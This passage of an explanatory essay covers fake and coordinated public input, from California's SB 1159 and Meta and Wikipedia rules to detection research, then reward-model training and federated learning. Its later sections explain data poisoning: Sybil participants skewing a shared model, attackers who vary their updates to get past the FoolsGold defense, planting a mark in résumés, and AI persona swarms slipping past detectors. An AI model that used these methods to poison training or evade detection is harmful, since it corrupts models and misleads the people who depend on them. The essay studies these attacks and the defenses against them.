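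Sponsor disclosure would have let the South Coast board know who paid for the campaign, which Klink would not say. Like other labels, it leaves board members to decide what to make of the information. But a sponsor's name doesn't show whether the senders are real. In 2017, the broadband companies paid for millions of fake comments, apparently without knowing it. Disclosure can also be too vague to help. For example, public records showed the amount of Chevron's payment but left its purpose unclear. Requiring groups to name their small donors would create the same danger of reprisals as disclosing a membership list, so a rule would be better if it covered only large payments for specific campaigns.

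Sampling comments is probably the best first step for an agency that wants to know roughly how many people object. It tests whether people authorized their comments, and it doesn't require the agency to judge whether they should have coordinated. Checking everyone's identity is easier to justify if sampling has found a serious problem.

### California's SB 1159

California already had a law against deceptive bots, but it covers only attempts to sell something or influence a vote in an election, so it doesn't apply to emails sent to an air district. Senator Christopher Cabaldon cited both air district cases in support of a broader bill, SB 1159, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. The bill passed the Assembly 74–0 and the Senate 37–0, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), which reproduces the final text. Under California's usual schedule, the law will take effect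 on January 1, 2027.

The act specifies that, in seven state laws on matters such as open meetings, public records, rulemaking and environmental review, "person," "member of the public" and similar terms do not include AI systems, autonomous agents or robots. It also prohibits knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a human being contacted a government agency.

The first change may do little. *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis of the bill, points out that no government agency was treating AI systems as people anyway.

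The second targets fabricated input but applies only when somebody uses AI. If Clevinger is right that the South Coast campaign used no AI, the ban would not have covered it even if every name on the emails had been misused. A company that submitted one letter under thousands of stolen names could also avoid the ban, although other laws against fraud or identity theft might apply. The section containing the ban does not specify a penalty.

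### People who need AI to write

The bill originally had no exception for people who use AI to help them take part. The Assembly committee noted that AI tools help people draft comments, prepare testimony and request records, and may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. Cabaldon agreed to an amendment, and the final act lets a natural person use AI for their own engagement with government, including through assistive technology, as long as its volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person."

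A patient whose illness makes writing difficult, or someone who has never written to a regulator, can therefore ask a chatbot to turn notes into a letter. This could reduce the advantage that practiced writers have when agencies discount form letters. The act also applies to each person's use of AI separately. All 300 members of the patients' association could have software personalize the same letter, and each would still have sent only one letter.

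The exception covers natural persons, so it does not directly address an association that uses AI to draft its own comment. The limit on volume could also apply to people with good reasons to send an unusually large number of messages. The First Amendment Coalition, which opposed the bill before the amendment, gave the example of a reporter or researcher who sends the same records request to many agencies to find out how common a practice is.

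AI assistance can burden officials even when no one is deceiving them. In Britain, a service called Objector scans planning applications for possible grounds for objection and writes letters and speeches for residents. Two Kent residents designed it after estimating that they had spent hundreds of hours trying to navigate the planning process themselves. In its findings, the California legislature describes such British services as a threat to public agencies. But a resident who asks for help with one objection is doing what SB 1159 allows. If thousands of people do the same, officials will have more arguments to read, some of them good.

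The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) says the law makes clear that comments at local meetings must come from "real people, not AI bots." Officials will still have to tell the difference, and the act lets them use verification tools that developers must provide under another state law, the AI Transparency Act. According to the Assembly committee's description of that law, the tools identify AI-generated images, audio and video, so they might expose a fake speaker on a video call but would not help with an email.

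Oakland Privacy, another opponent, argued that officials would have no clear criteria for deciding which comments came from humans, and could not decide accurately without intruding on people's privacy. It also pointed out that bulk emails might be legitimate or fraudulent whether or not AI was involved. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare a real person to be an AI and exclude their comment from the record. The amendment protects that person's right to use AI, but the act does not set out a way for them to prove that they are a real person.

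## Who decides which coordination is inauthentic

California's SB 1159 leaves officials to work out which commenters are real people. Online platforms must also judge whether real people are acting together in ways that mislead or drown out others. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sets its own rules and does not publish most of its evidence. Wikipedia's volunteer editors write their rules in public and enforce them on one another.

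### How Meta's definition changed

Facebook, now Meta, introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in July 2018. Gleicher (2018), its head of cybersecurity policy, reported in *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* that the company had removed eight Pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts for this behavior. That December, Facebook said the term covered people or Pages that work together to deceive others about who they are or what they are doing.

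The definition soon became narrower. Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) limited it to efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts central to the operation. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, refers to "false identities" instead of fake accounts and drops the requirement that operators be trying to manipulate public debate. It adds that they must use adversarial methods to avoid detection or appear authentic.

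This definition requires both coordination and deception. Three hundred patients who post under their own names at their association's request are coordinated but deceive nobody, so the policy doesn't apply to them. One person who poses as 300 patients can violate it even if every post is true and polite, because the definition doesn't require harm.

Meta also dropped deception about the popularity of content from the policy's list of banned conduct, but it still has a milder response to some of that conduct. Under Meta's *Inauthentic sharing*, it reduces the distribution of posts from people or Pages that artificially boost views, for example by spreading the same content at high rates through seemingly unrelated Pages. This is a discount, since the posts stay up but reach fewer people. Meta says it does this because it wants people's feeds to represent the whole community.

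### Why Meta judges behavior instead of content

Meta says it enforces the policy without regard to content or ideology, so that people can trust those they interact with. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes a network that X took down, which included 200 accounts posting about electricity prices, strained power grids and the profits of data-center companies. Many Americans sincerely complain about the same things. A rule against the complaints would have silenced them too, which is a good argument for targeting false identities instead.

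Removing such networks can also protect many people. Giglietto reports in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* that a 2026 study found that deceptive networks identified by Meta reached 37 million US Facebook users in 2020. Three networks accounted for about 80% of that reach, so a company that found only the largest few would still prevent most of the exposure.

The legal scholar evelyn douek doubts that focusing on behavior keeps politics out of decisions about which coordination is inauthentic. Her Slate article *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020) discusses a prank in which TikTok users and K-pop fans reserved tickets for Donald Trump's June 2020 rally in Tulsa without intending to go. They deleted their videos after a day or two to hide the plan, and swapped advice on signing up with false details. Just under 6,200 people attended the rally in the 19,000-seat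 arena, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Did TikTok teens and K-pop fans punk Trump's comeback rally?* (2020), although it's debatable how much the prank affected attendance.

Facebook's head of security told douek that the prank did not meet the company's definition, because it involved no fake accounts and did not mislead Facebook's own users. She asked how people would have reacted if followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory had done the same to a Biden rally. She thinks there can be no exception for coordination in a good cause, because people will never agree on which causes are good.

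Her second example is closer to aggregation. Fourteen large Facebook Pages that claimed to be independent published the same articles from the Daily Wire, a conservative site, at the same time and with the same text. Facebook said this was not coordinated inauthentic behavior because the accounts were not fake, though it later said the Pages had broken its rules on branded content. The New York Times had reported that Facebook held back for fear of seeming biased against conservatives. Facebook disputed this, and an outsider could not tell who was right.

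François and douek (2021), in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*, give several reasons to want an outside check:

- **Companies disagree.** Facebook disclosed domestic US networks linked to the conservative group Turning Point USA and to Trump's associate Roger Stone. Both operated on several platforms, but neither appeared in Google's or Twitter's disclosures.
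- **Companies make mistakes.** Twitter had to correct its records after it wrongly connected 228 accounts with Russia. It later linked them to Venezuela.
- **Governments have their own interests.** France sent Facebook evidence of a Russian campaign in Africa while people associated with the French military were running one there themselves.

These examples show that Facebook had discretion and that nobody outside the company had enough information to check its choice, but they don't show that it favored one party.

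### The removal of Querdenken accounts

On September 16, 2021, ten days before Germany's federal election, Facebook removed a network linked to Querdenken, a loose movement that protested against Covid-19 restrictions. Dawn's *The big delete* puts the total at nearly 150 accounts, Pages and groups. In *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*, Gleicher (2021) says the people behind the network used both authentic and duplicate accounts to spread health misinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence. He also cites public reports that the group had attacked journalists, police and medical workers.

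Most of the people were using their real identities, so the existing policy did not fit. Facebook instead announced a rule against "coordinated social harm," which covers networks of mainly authentic users who organize to break its other rules repeatedly. It had already been removing individual posts, but Gleicher argued that the network as a whole did far more harm than any one post or account. He also said Facebook was not banning all Querdenken content.

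The cases so far combine the three tests differently:

| Case | Coordinated? | False identities central? | Harm under other rules? | Facebook's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulsa ticket prank | Yes | No, according to Facebook | Not an issue | Outside the policy |
| Daily Wire Pages | Apparently | No, according to Facebook | Broke branded content rules | Outside the policy |
| Querdenken network | Yes | Mostly not | Yes | Removed under the new rule |

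In the Querdenken case, coordination made existing violations more serious. That approach would not threaten a patients' association whose members broke no rules. But a large protest movement nearly always has some members whose posts break the rules, and Facebook did not say whether each account it removed had broken one.

Cliff Lampe, a professor of information, welcomed the change in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Lampe lauds Facebook's removal of misinformation account network* (2021). He compared removing accounts one at a time to stamping on cockroaches, because there are always more. David Agranovich, who led Facebook's work on disrupting such threats, told reporters that the company had to distinguish harmful networks from people who "organically come together to organize for social change," as SpaceDaily reported.

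Facebook gave little indication of how it would do that. François and douek point out that it announced the rule in a vague blog post, had not yet added it to its Community Standards, and left "social" and "harm" undefined. Verfassungsblog's *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (2021) accepts that the accounts were spreading misinformation, but objects that the removal had no legal basis except the company's own standards. People who wanted to organize a lawful protest could not have checked beforehand what the rule prohibited.

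### Wikipedia's rules on recruited allies

Suppose Wikipedia editors are debating whether to delete an article about a new treatment, and the patients' association emails its 300 members asking them to support keeping it. Meta's policy on inauthentic behavior would not forbid a similar appeal on Facebook, but Wikipedia's guideline on canvassing does forbid this one. Editors may tell others about a discussion if they do so openly, in neutral language, to a limited number of people, and without choosing people for their opinions. A neutral notice on a public page for medical editors would be allowed. The association's email is private, one-sided, and sent to a large audience that mostly agrees with the association.

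Wikipedia editors use the unflattering name "meatpuppets" for real people who register after being recruited to support one side. In 2005 Wikipedia's elected Arbitration Committee decided that when editors can't tell whether accounts belong to one person or to several people with similar habits, they may treat them all as one user. This saves editors from having to prove who owns each account, but it can lead them to treat several real people as one.

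Wikipedia can be strict about recruitment because it doesn't decide whether to delete an article by counting votes. A deletion debate normally runs for at least seven days, and then an editor who took no part in it, usually an administrator, closes it. The closer decides which arguments are strongest under Wikipedia's policies and can disregard those with no basis in them. If 300 members write that the treatment helped them, and two editors show that no independent publication has covered it in depth, the closer should delete the article. But a member who finds three thorough medical reviews could save it, even though the association recruited her.

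Numbers still have some influence. When both sides have reasonable arguments, a closer will rarely find a consensus for the view of a small minority. Editors can also note beside a comment that its writer has made few other edits, and the closer decides what that means. Judging arguments by policy favors people who know the policies.

Volunteers do nearly all the enforcement on Wikipedia. Administrators, whom other editors select, can block accounts. A smaller group can compare technical data such as IP addresses, which may reveal that one person runs several accounts but not that 300 people received the same email. Administrators can also block accounts for behavior alone, but a patient who joins by herself to work on the article about her illness may look exactly like a recruit, since she too has a new account and a single interest.

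She would at least have several ways to object. Anyone can ask a closer to reconsider a deletion and then request a public review by other editors. Someone who has lost editing rights can usually appeal on their own talk page, where a different administrator considers the request. The Arbitration Committee hears some of the remaining cases, including those that depend on private evidence. Appealing takes time and a familiarity with the site that new editors are least likely to have.

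### How well software detects coordination

Meta and Wikipedia both rely partly on investigators who can examine accounts closely. Outside researchers can usually see only public posts. They connect two accounts if both share the same URL, hashtag or text within a short period, such as a minute, and then look for groups of accounts with many such connections.

Fans and activists can produce the same patterns as malicious campaigns. In June 2020, fans of the band BTS matched its $1 million donation to groups supporting Black Lives Matter within about 24 hours, according to The Intercept (2020). They also filled hashtags such as #AllLivesMatter with video clips of Korean singers. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021), a study of Twitter around the 2019 British election, examined a small, extremely coordinated community. A test based on coordination alone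 would have flagged it as malicious, but its members were protesting activists. The study found more worrying signs in one of the least coordinated communities, where the users who coordinated more also spread more propaganda.

Few studies have measured error rates for fans. When Vargas and colleagues tested the Twitter classifier described earlier, they used security researchers to represent communities with a shared interest, including sports fans. Researchers discussing a conference probably act less in unison than K-pop fans. The share of alarms that were correct also depended heavily on how common campaigns were. It was about 60%, the figure given earlier, when campaigns made up a quarter of the groups, and 28% when they made up a tenth, although the classifier then also had fewer campaigns to learn from. Campaigns are probably even rarer on a real platform.

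Apparent coordination can disappear when the accounts involved are compared with ordinary ones. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) reexamined claims that some governments had coordinated their information operations on Twitter. Once it included accounts that took part in the same conversations but did not belong to any operation, it found no statistically significant evidence of coordination between any pair of states it analyzed.

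Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, show how much depends on what an investigator attributes to chance. They studied seven kinds of action, such as reposting or using a hashtag, in 26 operations whose accounts Twitter had identified. For each pair of accounts, they asked how often independent users would act so close together in time. One version of the test assumed only that people acted at some point while that kind of action was in use, so even a shared daily routine counted as suspicious. Another allowed for the rush to share an item when it goes viral. Their theory predicted easy detection in 84% of the combinations of operation and action under the first version, and in 36% under the second.

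Their methods also found an unusually dense cluster in almost every dataset, even when they missed the operation, so a dense cluster is not by itself evidence of a campaign. Pooling all seven kinds of action typically produced a group in which only 4% to 22% of the accounts belonged to the operation, depending on the assumption about chance. Using a single kind of action often gave better results.

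Twitter's labels for which accounts belonged to an operation may also be misleading. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that platforms mostly catch operations that make little effort to hide their timing, so a detector that detects those well might miss more careful ones. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) adds that platforms' labels do not specify which accounts coordinated directly with each other.

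### Campaigns run by AI

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided the labeling problem by creating their own campaigns. They took real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran, and added 5 to 20 invented channels that pushed a fictional story written by AI. They did not post the invented messages on Telegram.

Software that looked for identical text found every copied campaign, but did no better than chance when the AI reworded each post. The test for shared timing failed when posts were spread over six hours, and the test for shared links failed when posts left them out. Comparing posts by meaning worked much better, reliably ranking campaign channels above ordinary ones when each campaign channel promoted the story four times a day, even if half wrote in Russian and half in English.

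The method worked poorly when each campaign channel made one vague claim a day in its own style. To catch 80% of those channels, it also had to flag 16.6% of the ordinary ones. With ten campaign channels and 195 ordinary ones, that means eight correct flags and about 32 false ones.

The false alarms fell unevenly across political groups. The software flagged 30% of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A different method, which compared wording, flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. These figures are rough because there were only eight Israeli channels, but they suggest that a company could change which side gets flagged more by choosing a different detector, even if it never considered anyone's politics.

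People who believe a campaign's messages may also come to look like part of it. *Who's in the Gang?* (2020) warns that sincere activists can unknowingly help a state operation by repeating its messages. Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran a simulation where AI agents played the ordinary channels. In one set of runs, the detector flagged about 65 innocent channels, 11 of which had picked up the campaign's story and restated it. The detector failed in this simulation anyway, because the AI agents all wrote so much alike.

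Groups of AI accounts could make these problems much worse. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) describes how one operator could run thousands of personas that remember past conversations and adapt to each community. Detectors rely on accounts being suspiciously similar, which these personas would not be. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination seen in real campaigns without direct human control. A rule based on who gave the instructions might then give no clear answer. Meta's test of false identities would still work in principle if the agents posed as people.

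### Proof, notice and appeal

The people a rule affects need to be able to read it, whoever sets it. According to Slate, companies usually object that publishing the details helps bad actors get around the rules. The objection has some force, and Joel Miller made a similar point about one of Gitcoin's methods for grouping donors. But a company can publish what it prohibits without revealing how it finds violations. Wikipedia, for example, publishes its canvassing guideline but keeps the results of technical checks private.

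The burden of proof matters more, because people can rarely prove that they did not coordinate. If software flags 300 patients for posting similar messages, they are unlikely to have any record showing that they acted independently. With error rates like those above, a flag justifies investigating the accounts, or perhaps asking their holders to confirm who they are, but not removing them. Discounting their input does less damage than removing them, but people are less likely to notice it, so they may never get the chance to object.

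European Union law now addresses this last problem. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, platforms must describe their content restrictions in their terms, including any use of algorithms, and apply them with regard for users' fundamental rights. When a platform removes a post, shows it to fewer people or suspends an account, it generally has to give the user a specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automation, and how to appeal. The main exceptions are for users whose contact details the platform doesn't have and for deceptive, high-volume commercial content.

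All but the smallest platforms must also give users at least six months to complain free of charge, and cannot let software alone decide those complaints. Users can then go to court or to an independent dispute settlement body, whose decision does not bind the platform. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram were breaking these rules, partly because users who appealed could not submit explanations or evidence, which is the main purpose of an appeal for someone accused of coordinating.

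The act also requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce certain risks to society, such as harm to elections, and to consider how fake accounts and other inauthentic use contribute to them. It does not define which coordination is inauthentic, so companies still decide that themselves. Facebook could still repeat the Querdenken removal today under its own rule, but it would have to put the rule in its terms and give the account holders reasons and a way to appeal.

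These rights cover posts and accounts, but it is much less clear that they cover ratings, so a platform that counted the 300 patients' ratings at half weight might not have to tell the patients.

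## Training a shared AI model on similar feedback

A developer could apply such a discount to the 300 patients' ratings when training its model. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) call it the main way that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google make their language models more capable and controllable.

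### From ratings to a reward score

The method has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score, so that the gaps between scores match people's choices.
3. The developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers without drifting too far from its original behavior.

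The second step usually assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If 580 of 1,000 people choose A, the gap that fits best is ln(580/420), or 0.32 in A's favor. If the association's ratings count for half, the gap shrinks to 0.02. If they count as one rating, B leads by 0.40.

The third step can greatly magnify these gaps. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an ideal case in which training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(β × gap), where the developer chooses β. Suppose β is 10 and the original model gives the two answers equally often. The trained model then gives A 96% of the time if the patients count in full, 56% if they count for half, and 2% if they count once.

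Fitting one score to pooled ratings also favors whoever rates most, because the calculation adds a penalty for each comparison regardless of who made it. Suppose there are ten questions, each with an A-style and a B-style answer, and the 300 members rate all ten while the other 700 people rate one each. The members are 30% of the raters but supply 81% of the ratings, so A-style answers get 89% of the choices instead of the 58% they would get if each person counted equally. A developer that records who rated what can restore the 58% by dividing the weight of each rating by the number of ratings that person submitted, without deciding whether the members are too similar.

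The usual method treats disagreement as noise around one true score. Conitzer and colleagues write that when raters want different things, pooling their ratings becomes a "rather intransparent or flawed" way to aggregate preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues' survey, many prominent developers go further and replace the ratings of each pair with the majority's choice before training. If 580 people chose A and 420 chose B, the 420 then have no effect on that comparison, and a small discount that reversed the majority would leave the 580 with no effect instead.

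### How FoolsGold discounts similar participants

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. Each participant, such as a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a server an update, a list of changes to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior). The server averages the updates, sends out the new model and repeats the process.

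One actor can gain influence by joining under many names. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) demonstrated this with ten honest participants who each held pictures of one handwritten digit. Only one of them had any 1s, so two fake participants were enough to make the model read 96% of 1s as 7s.

Their defense, FoolsGold, reduces the weight of participants whose updates repeatedly point in the same direction. In each round, the server does the following:

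1. Add up all the updates that each participant has sent so far.
2. Compare every two totals by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The server can limit the comparison to the parameters that matter most for the predictions.
3. Find each participant's highest similarity to anyone else.
4. Lower a participant's similarity to a counterpart who is even more similar to somebody else. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning, and it protects honest participants who happen to resemble a group of fakes.
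5. Subtract each participant's highest remaining similarity from 1, then rescale the results so that the largest is 1. Call the result a.
6. Give each participant a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)) + 0.5, raising negative weights to 0 and lowering weights above 1 to 1.

The last step matters because fakes are rarely identical. If each one kept a tiny weight, an attacker could compensate by adding more fakes.

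FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 fake participants against ten honest ones while keeping the model accurate. It did worst against a single attacker, because it detects attackers by their similarity to each other, so Fung and colleagues recommended combining it with another defense. They also found that an attacker who knew the method could evade it, but in one setting would need at least ten fake participants for each honest participant opposing the attack.

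The server has to see every participant's updates to compare them. FoolsGold therefore doesn't work with secure aggregation, a privacy technique that hospitals might want because it hides individual updates.

### Three hospitals with the same rare disease

Suppose ten honest hospitals train a model together. Three of them treat the same rare disease and send similar updates. The other seven treat different kinds of patients, and the highest similarity that any of them has to another hospital is 0.2. The steps above give the three hospitals these weights:

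| Similarity among the three | Value of a | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.375 | 0 |

Pardoning doesn't help the three hospitals, because they are all equally similar to one another. At a similarity of 0.7 the server ignores all of them, and if no other hospital treats the disease, the model learns nothing about it. The cluster weights derived earlier for averages would be less harsh, giving the three the combined influence of one hospital even if they had all submitted the same records. If they treated different patients, they may have supplied nearly three hospitals' worth of evidence.

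Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold with different amounts of overlap in participants' data, from none, where each participant had one category of images, to complete, where everyone had an even mix. The attack succeeded less than 1% of the time at every level of overlap. But they changed the overlap for all ten honest participants together, and when these are all about equally similar, the rescaling in step 5 restores them to full weight. The rescaling doesn't protect the three hospitals, because the other seven are less alike. In another test, on records of network traffic, FoolsGold penalized an honest participant as if it were colluding with the attacker.

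Later papers disagree about how similar honest updates are. *Shielding Federated Learning* (2022) found that their cosine similarity fell close to zero after several rounds, even when everyone had the same kind of data. This is somewhat reassuring, but FoolsGold compares the totals of all past updates, which include the early rounds. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports a case closer to the three hospitals. When a newcomer's data were distributed like an existing participant's, FoolsGold effectively stopped both from contributing, even if they had no records in common. The paper treats this as a privacy leak because a newcomer who loses influence can infer that somebody with similar data is taking part.

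Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested FoolsGold on 546,028 real hospital admissions, which they divided among ten simulated hospitals. The model predicted which patients would die in the hospital. Its score was how often it gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. With no attack, the model trained with FoolsGold scored 0.889, slightly better than with plain averaging. It scored 0.888 when attacked by identical fake participants, even when they made up 60% of all participants.

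The result reversed when five fakes varied their updates. The honest hospitals' updates reflected the same medical patterns, so they now looked more alike than the fakes' updates. FoolsGold gradually shifted all the weight to the fakes, and the score fell to 0.464. Fung and colleagues had resisted this kind of evasion by comparing only the most important parameters. Tertulino and colleagues left that option out, so the full version might have done better. But the failure shows that a method that discounts similar updates can penalize honest participants for agreeing.

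Tertulino and colleagues preferred to check identities. In their system, an authority such as a licensing board gives each hospital a digital credential, and the server ignores updates from anyone without one. This kept out every fake participant, whatever its updates looked like, and would let all three rare-disease hospitals keep their full weight. However, checking credentials can't stop a real hospital from sending bad data. When the two largest hospitals mislabeled their own records, the score fell to 0.411 on average, but recovered to 0.893 when the server used the median of the hospitals' values for each parameter instead of the mean.

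FoolsGold would exclude the three hospitals' updates for being too similar to each other. Taking the median could also exclude them, because they differ too much from the updates of the other seven. If only the three change a parameter, the median change is zero.

### Discounting similar answers instead of similar people

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang propose a discount for a different kind of similarity, between the answers that raters compare. Language models usually write these answers, and they may word one answer in many ways and another in only a few. These near-duplicates, or clones, can change which answer the reward model prefers.

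Halpern and colleagues explain that, with more than two answers, the standard method ranks them by how often each would beat a randomly chosen alternative. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule. Suppose there is a third answer, C, and 58% of raters still prefer A to B, while 60% prefer A to C and 70% prefer B to C. The table gives each answer's average success, counting a comparison with itself or an exact copy as one half.

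| Answers in the comparison | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| A, B, C and a copy of C, all weighted equally | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| The same four, with C and its copy sharing one weight | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The extra copy of C makes B the winner, although nobody has changed their mind. B benefits because it does especially well against C, which now appears twice.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang call a training method robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a new answer within ε of an existing one has two results. No existing answer's score changes by more than δ, and the new answer's score is within δ of the score of the answer it resembles. The condition applies when there are enough ratings to reflect the population's preferences accurately. The researchers prove that the standard training method does not meet this condition.

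Their alternative represents each answer as a point in a space where similar texts are close together. An answer's weight w is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. The developer then chooses the scores r that minimize

−Σ w(x) w(y) p(x, y) log[1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x)))] + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)².

The first sum runs over pairs of answers, and p(x, y) is the share of raters who prefer x to y. The second sum keeps scores from becoming extreme, and the positive number λ controls how strongly. With equal weights, the formula gives the standard method.

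For example, three answers at the corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a fourth answer is added close to the third, the first two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The near-duplicates have a combined weight of 0.42, slightly more than the third answer had alone, but the fourth answer has 0.395 of that and the third has only 0.025.

To test the method, the three researchers had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of raters who valued food, art and romance differently. Adding near-duplicates changed the standard method's top-scoring topic from romance to art, while the weighted method's scores stayed roughly the same. The researchers note that the test shows the effect near-duplicates can have but doesn't measure how often they cause problems in practice.

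The developer also has to decide when two answers count as similar. Software that compares texts may rate advice to take 5 milligrams of a drug as almost identical to advice to take 50, but a patient needs the model to treat them as very different. The proof assumes that raters feel much the same about answers measured as similar, and that assumption fails in this case.

This method discounts similar options but not similar people. The algorithm has no information about the raters, and each of them counts equally in p. The association's 300 ratings still raise A's share from 40% to 58%. The method would affect the association only if the association could also submit answers, and submitted many rewordings of the same one.

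### When users coordinate their data on purpose

Some researchers see coordination as a way for users to gain influence over companies that train on their data. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, call their approach "decidedly not adversarial," because people are legitimately pursuing their own interests when they share data and coordinate. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) connects this idea to data strikes, in which users withhold their data to pressure a company.

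Hardt and colleagues tested it on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained models to identify up to ten skills from each résumé, while a simulated group tried to make the model associate an unobtrusive mark with a skill of its choice. When the group could change both the text and the skill labels of its members' résumés, it succeeded with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés, or under 0.5%. When it could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the skill, or 1% to 5% of the total. Even then, it couldn't consistently make the skill the model's top prediction.

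Such a small group could succeed because its mark was rare, so little else in the data contradicted what the group was training the model to do. The 300 patients don't have this advantage on a question that many other people rate. If the other 700 people divide as before, the association needs at least 141 members to win, about 17% of all raters. But if few outsiders rate answers about a rare illness, a group that supplies a tiny fraction of all the training data could decide how the model answers questions about it.

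People who could influence a model together may not organize to do it. Hardt and colleagues adapt Olson's argument about free riders. If joining costs c, and outsiders get a fraction γ of the members' benefit, joining is worthwhile only when that benefit exceeds c/(1 − γ). If joining costs $1 and outsiders get 90% of the benefit, the group must already be worth more than $10 to each member. In a shared model, every patient who asks about the illness gets answer A whether or not they helped, so γ is close to 1. Even a group that forms may coordinate badly. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that poor coordination could cut a group's success rate from 100% to just under 60%, and that a larger but less consistent group could do worse than a smaller one.

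Like patients, companies and political campaigns can organize. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to several groups acting at once and finds that the results depend on the groups' sizes and on how well their aims agree. If a drug company asked its employees to rate B highly, the patients' best defense might be to organize too, but the side that could recruit more raters would then have the advantage.

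### Why a developer might call this poisoning

A developer might describe the résumé strategy as data poisoning, which means changing training data to make a model misbehave. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that research on poisoning is technically the closest to their own. They measured success by adding the mark to résumés the model had not seen and counting how often the model predicted the chosen skill, whether or not the freelancer had it. If the platform used such a model, clients could hire freelancers who lacked the skill, and honest freelancers could lose work.

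The playlist campaigns described earlier are easier to defend. Listeners promoted a song by adding it to their own playlists, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* reports that recommendations for other users stayed largely the same. It contrasts this authentic use of a platform with adversarial techniques, which are often artificial and sometimes malicious. Both groups coordinated, but they differ in whether their data were false and who was left worse off by the change.

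If members really prefer A, the association did not fabricate its ratings. But if B gives the correct dose and A does not, the campaign could hurt the patients it was meant to help and others who never heard of it.

### What each approach would do to the association

A developer could adapt FoolsGold to compare people's rating histories instead of their model updates. This would be useless with only one question, because the 300 members would look exactly like the other 280 people who chose A, but it could distinguish people better with a hundred. Suppose members follow the association's advice on ten questions about their illness and agree only by chance on the other ninety. Their average similarity would be about 0.1, and they would probably keep their full weight. If one person instead ran 300 accounts with the same script for every question, those accounts would get no weight.

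A patient who rated only the ten questions about her illness would also get none, since her history would match that of every other member who did the same. Gitcoin's formula has a similar effect on donors who support only one project. The rule would most disadvantage people who came to the system because of their illness, who may know the most about it.

The developer can avoid some of these problems by choosing who rates, because an association can't easily get its members into a group that the developer has selected. Nor could it have filled the sample that helped write Anthropic's public constitution with its members. According to Conitzer and colleagues, developers and researchers have often recruited raters through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. But thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI used in 2025, come from whoever decides to click.

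Conitzer and colleagues also suggest letting people delegate their feedback to someone they trust. The 300 patients could then openly appoint the association's medical adviser, whose rating would count 300 times, instead of the whole group counting once. Delegation is better suited to giving each patient an equal say than to finding the right dose.

The choice matters less if the developer doesn't have to pick one winner. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose training several reward models, so that the share that prefers one answer to another matches the share of raters who do. The developer then trains a separate language model on each reward model, and can show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick one at random for each request. The developer doesn't need to know who the raters are or sort them into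 groups. The researchers consider such grouping unreliable because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

With the association's ratings at full weight, 58% of the reward models would prefer A and 42% would prefer B. The association would have increased A's share without taking B away from anyone. Fake accounts could increase A's share in the same way, so the developer would still need to keep them out. Letting users choose would work well if A were kinder and B more direct. If the answers recommended different doses and B were right, picking a model at random would give 58% of patients the wrong dose.
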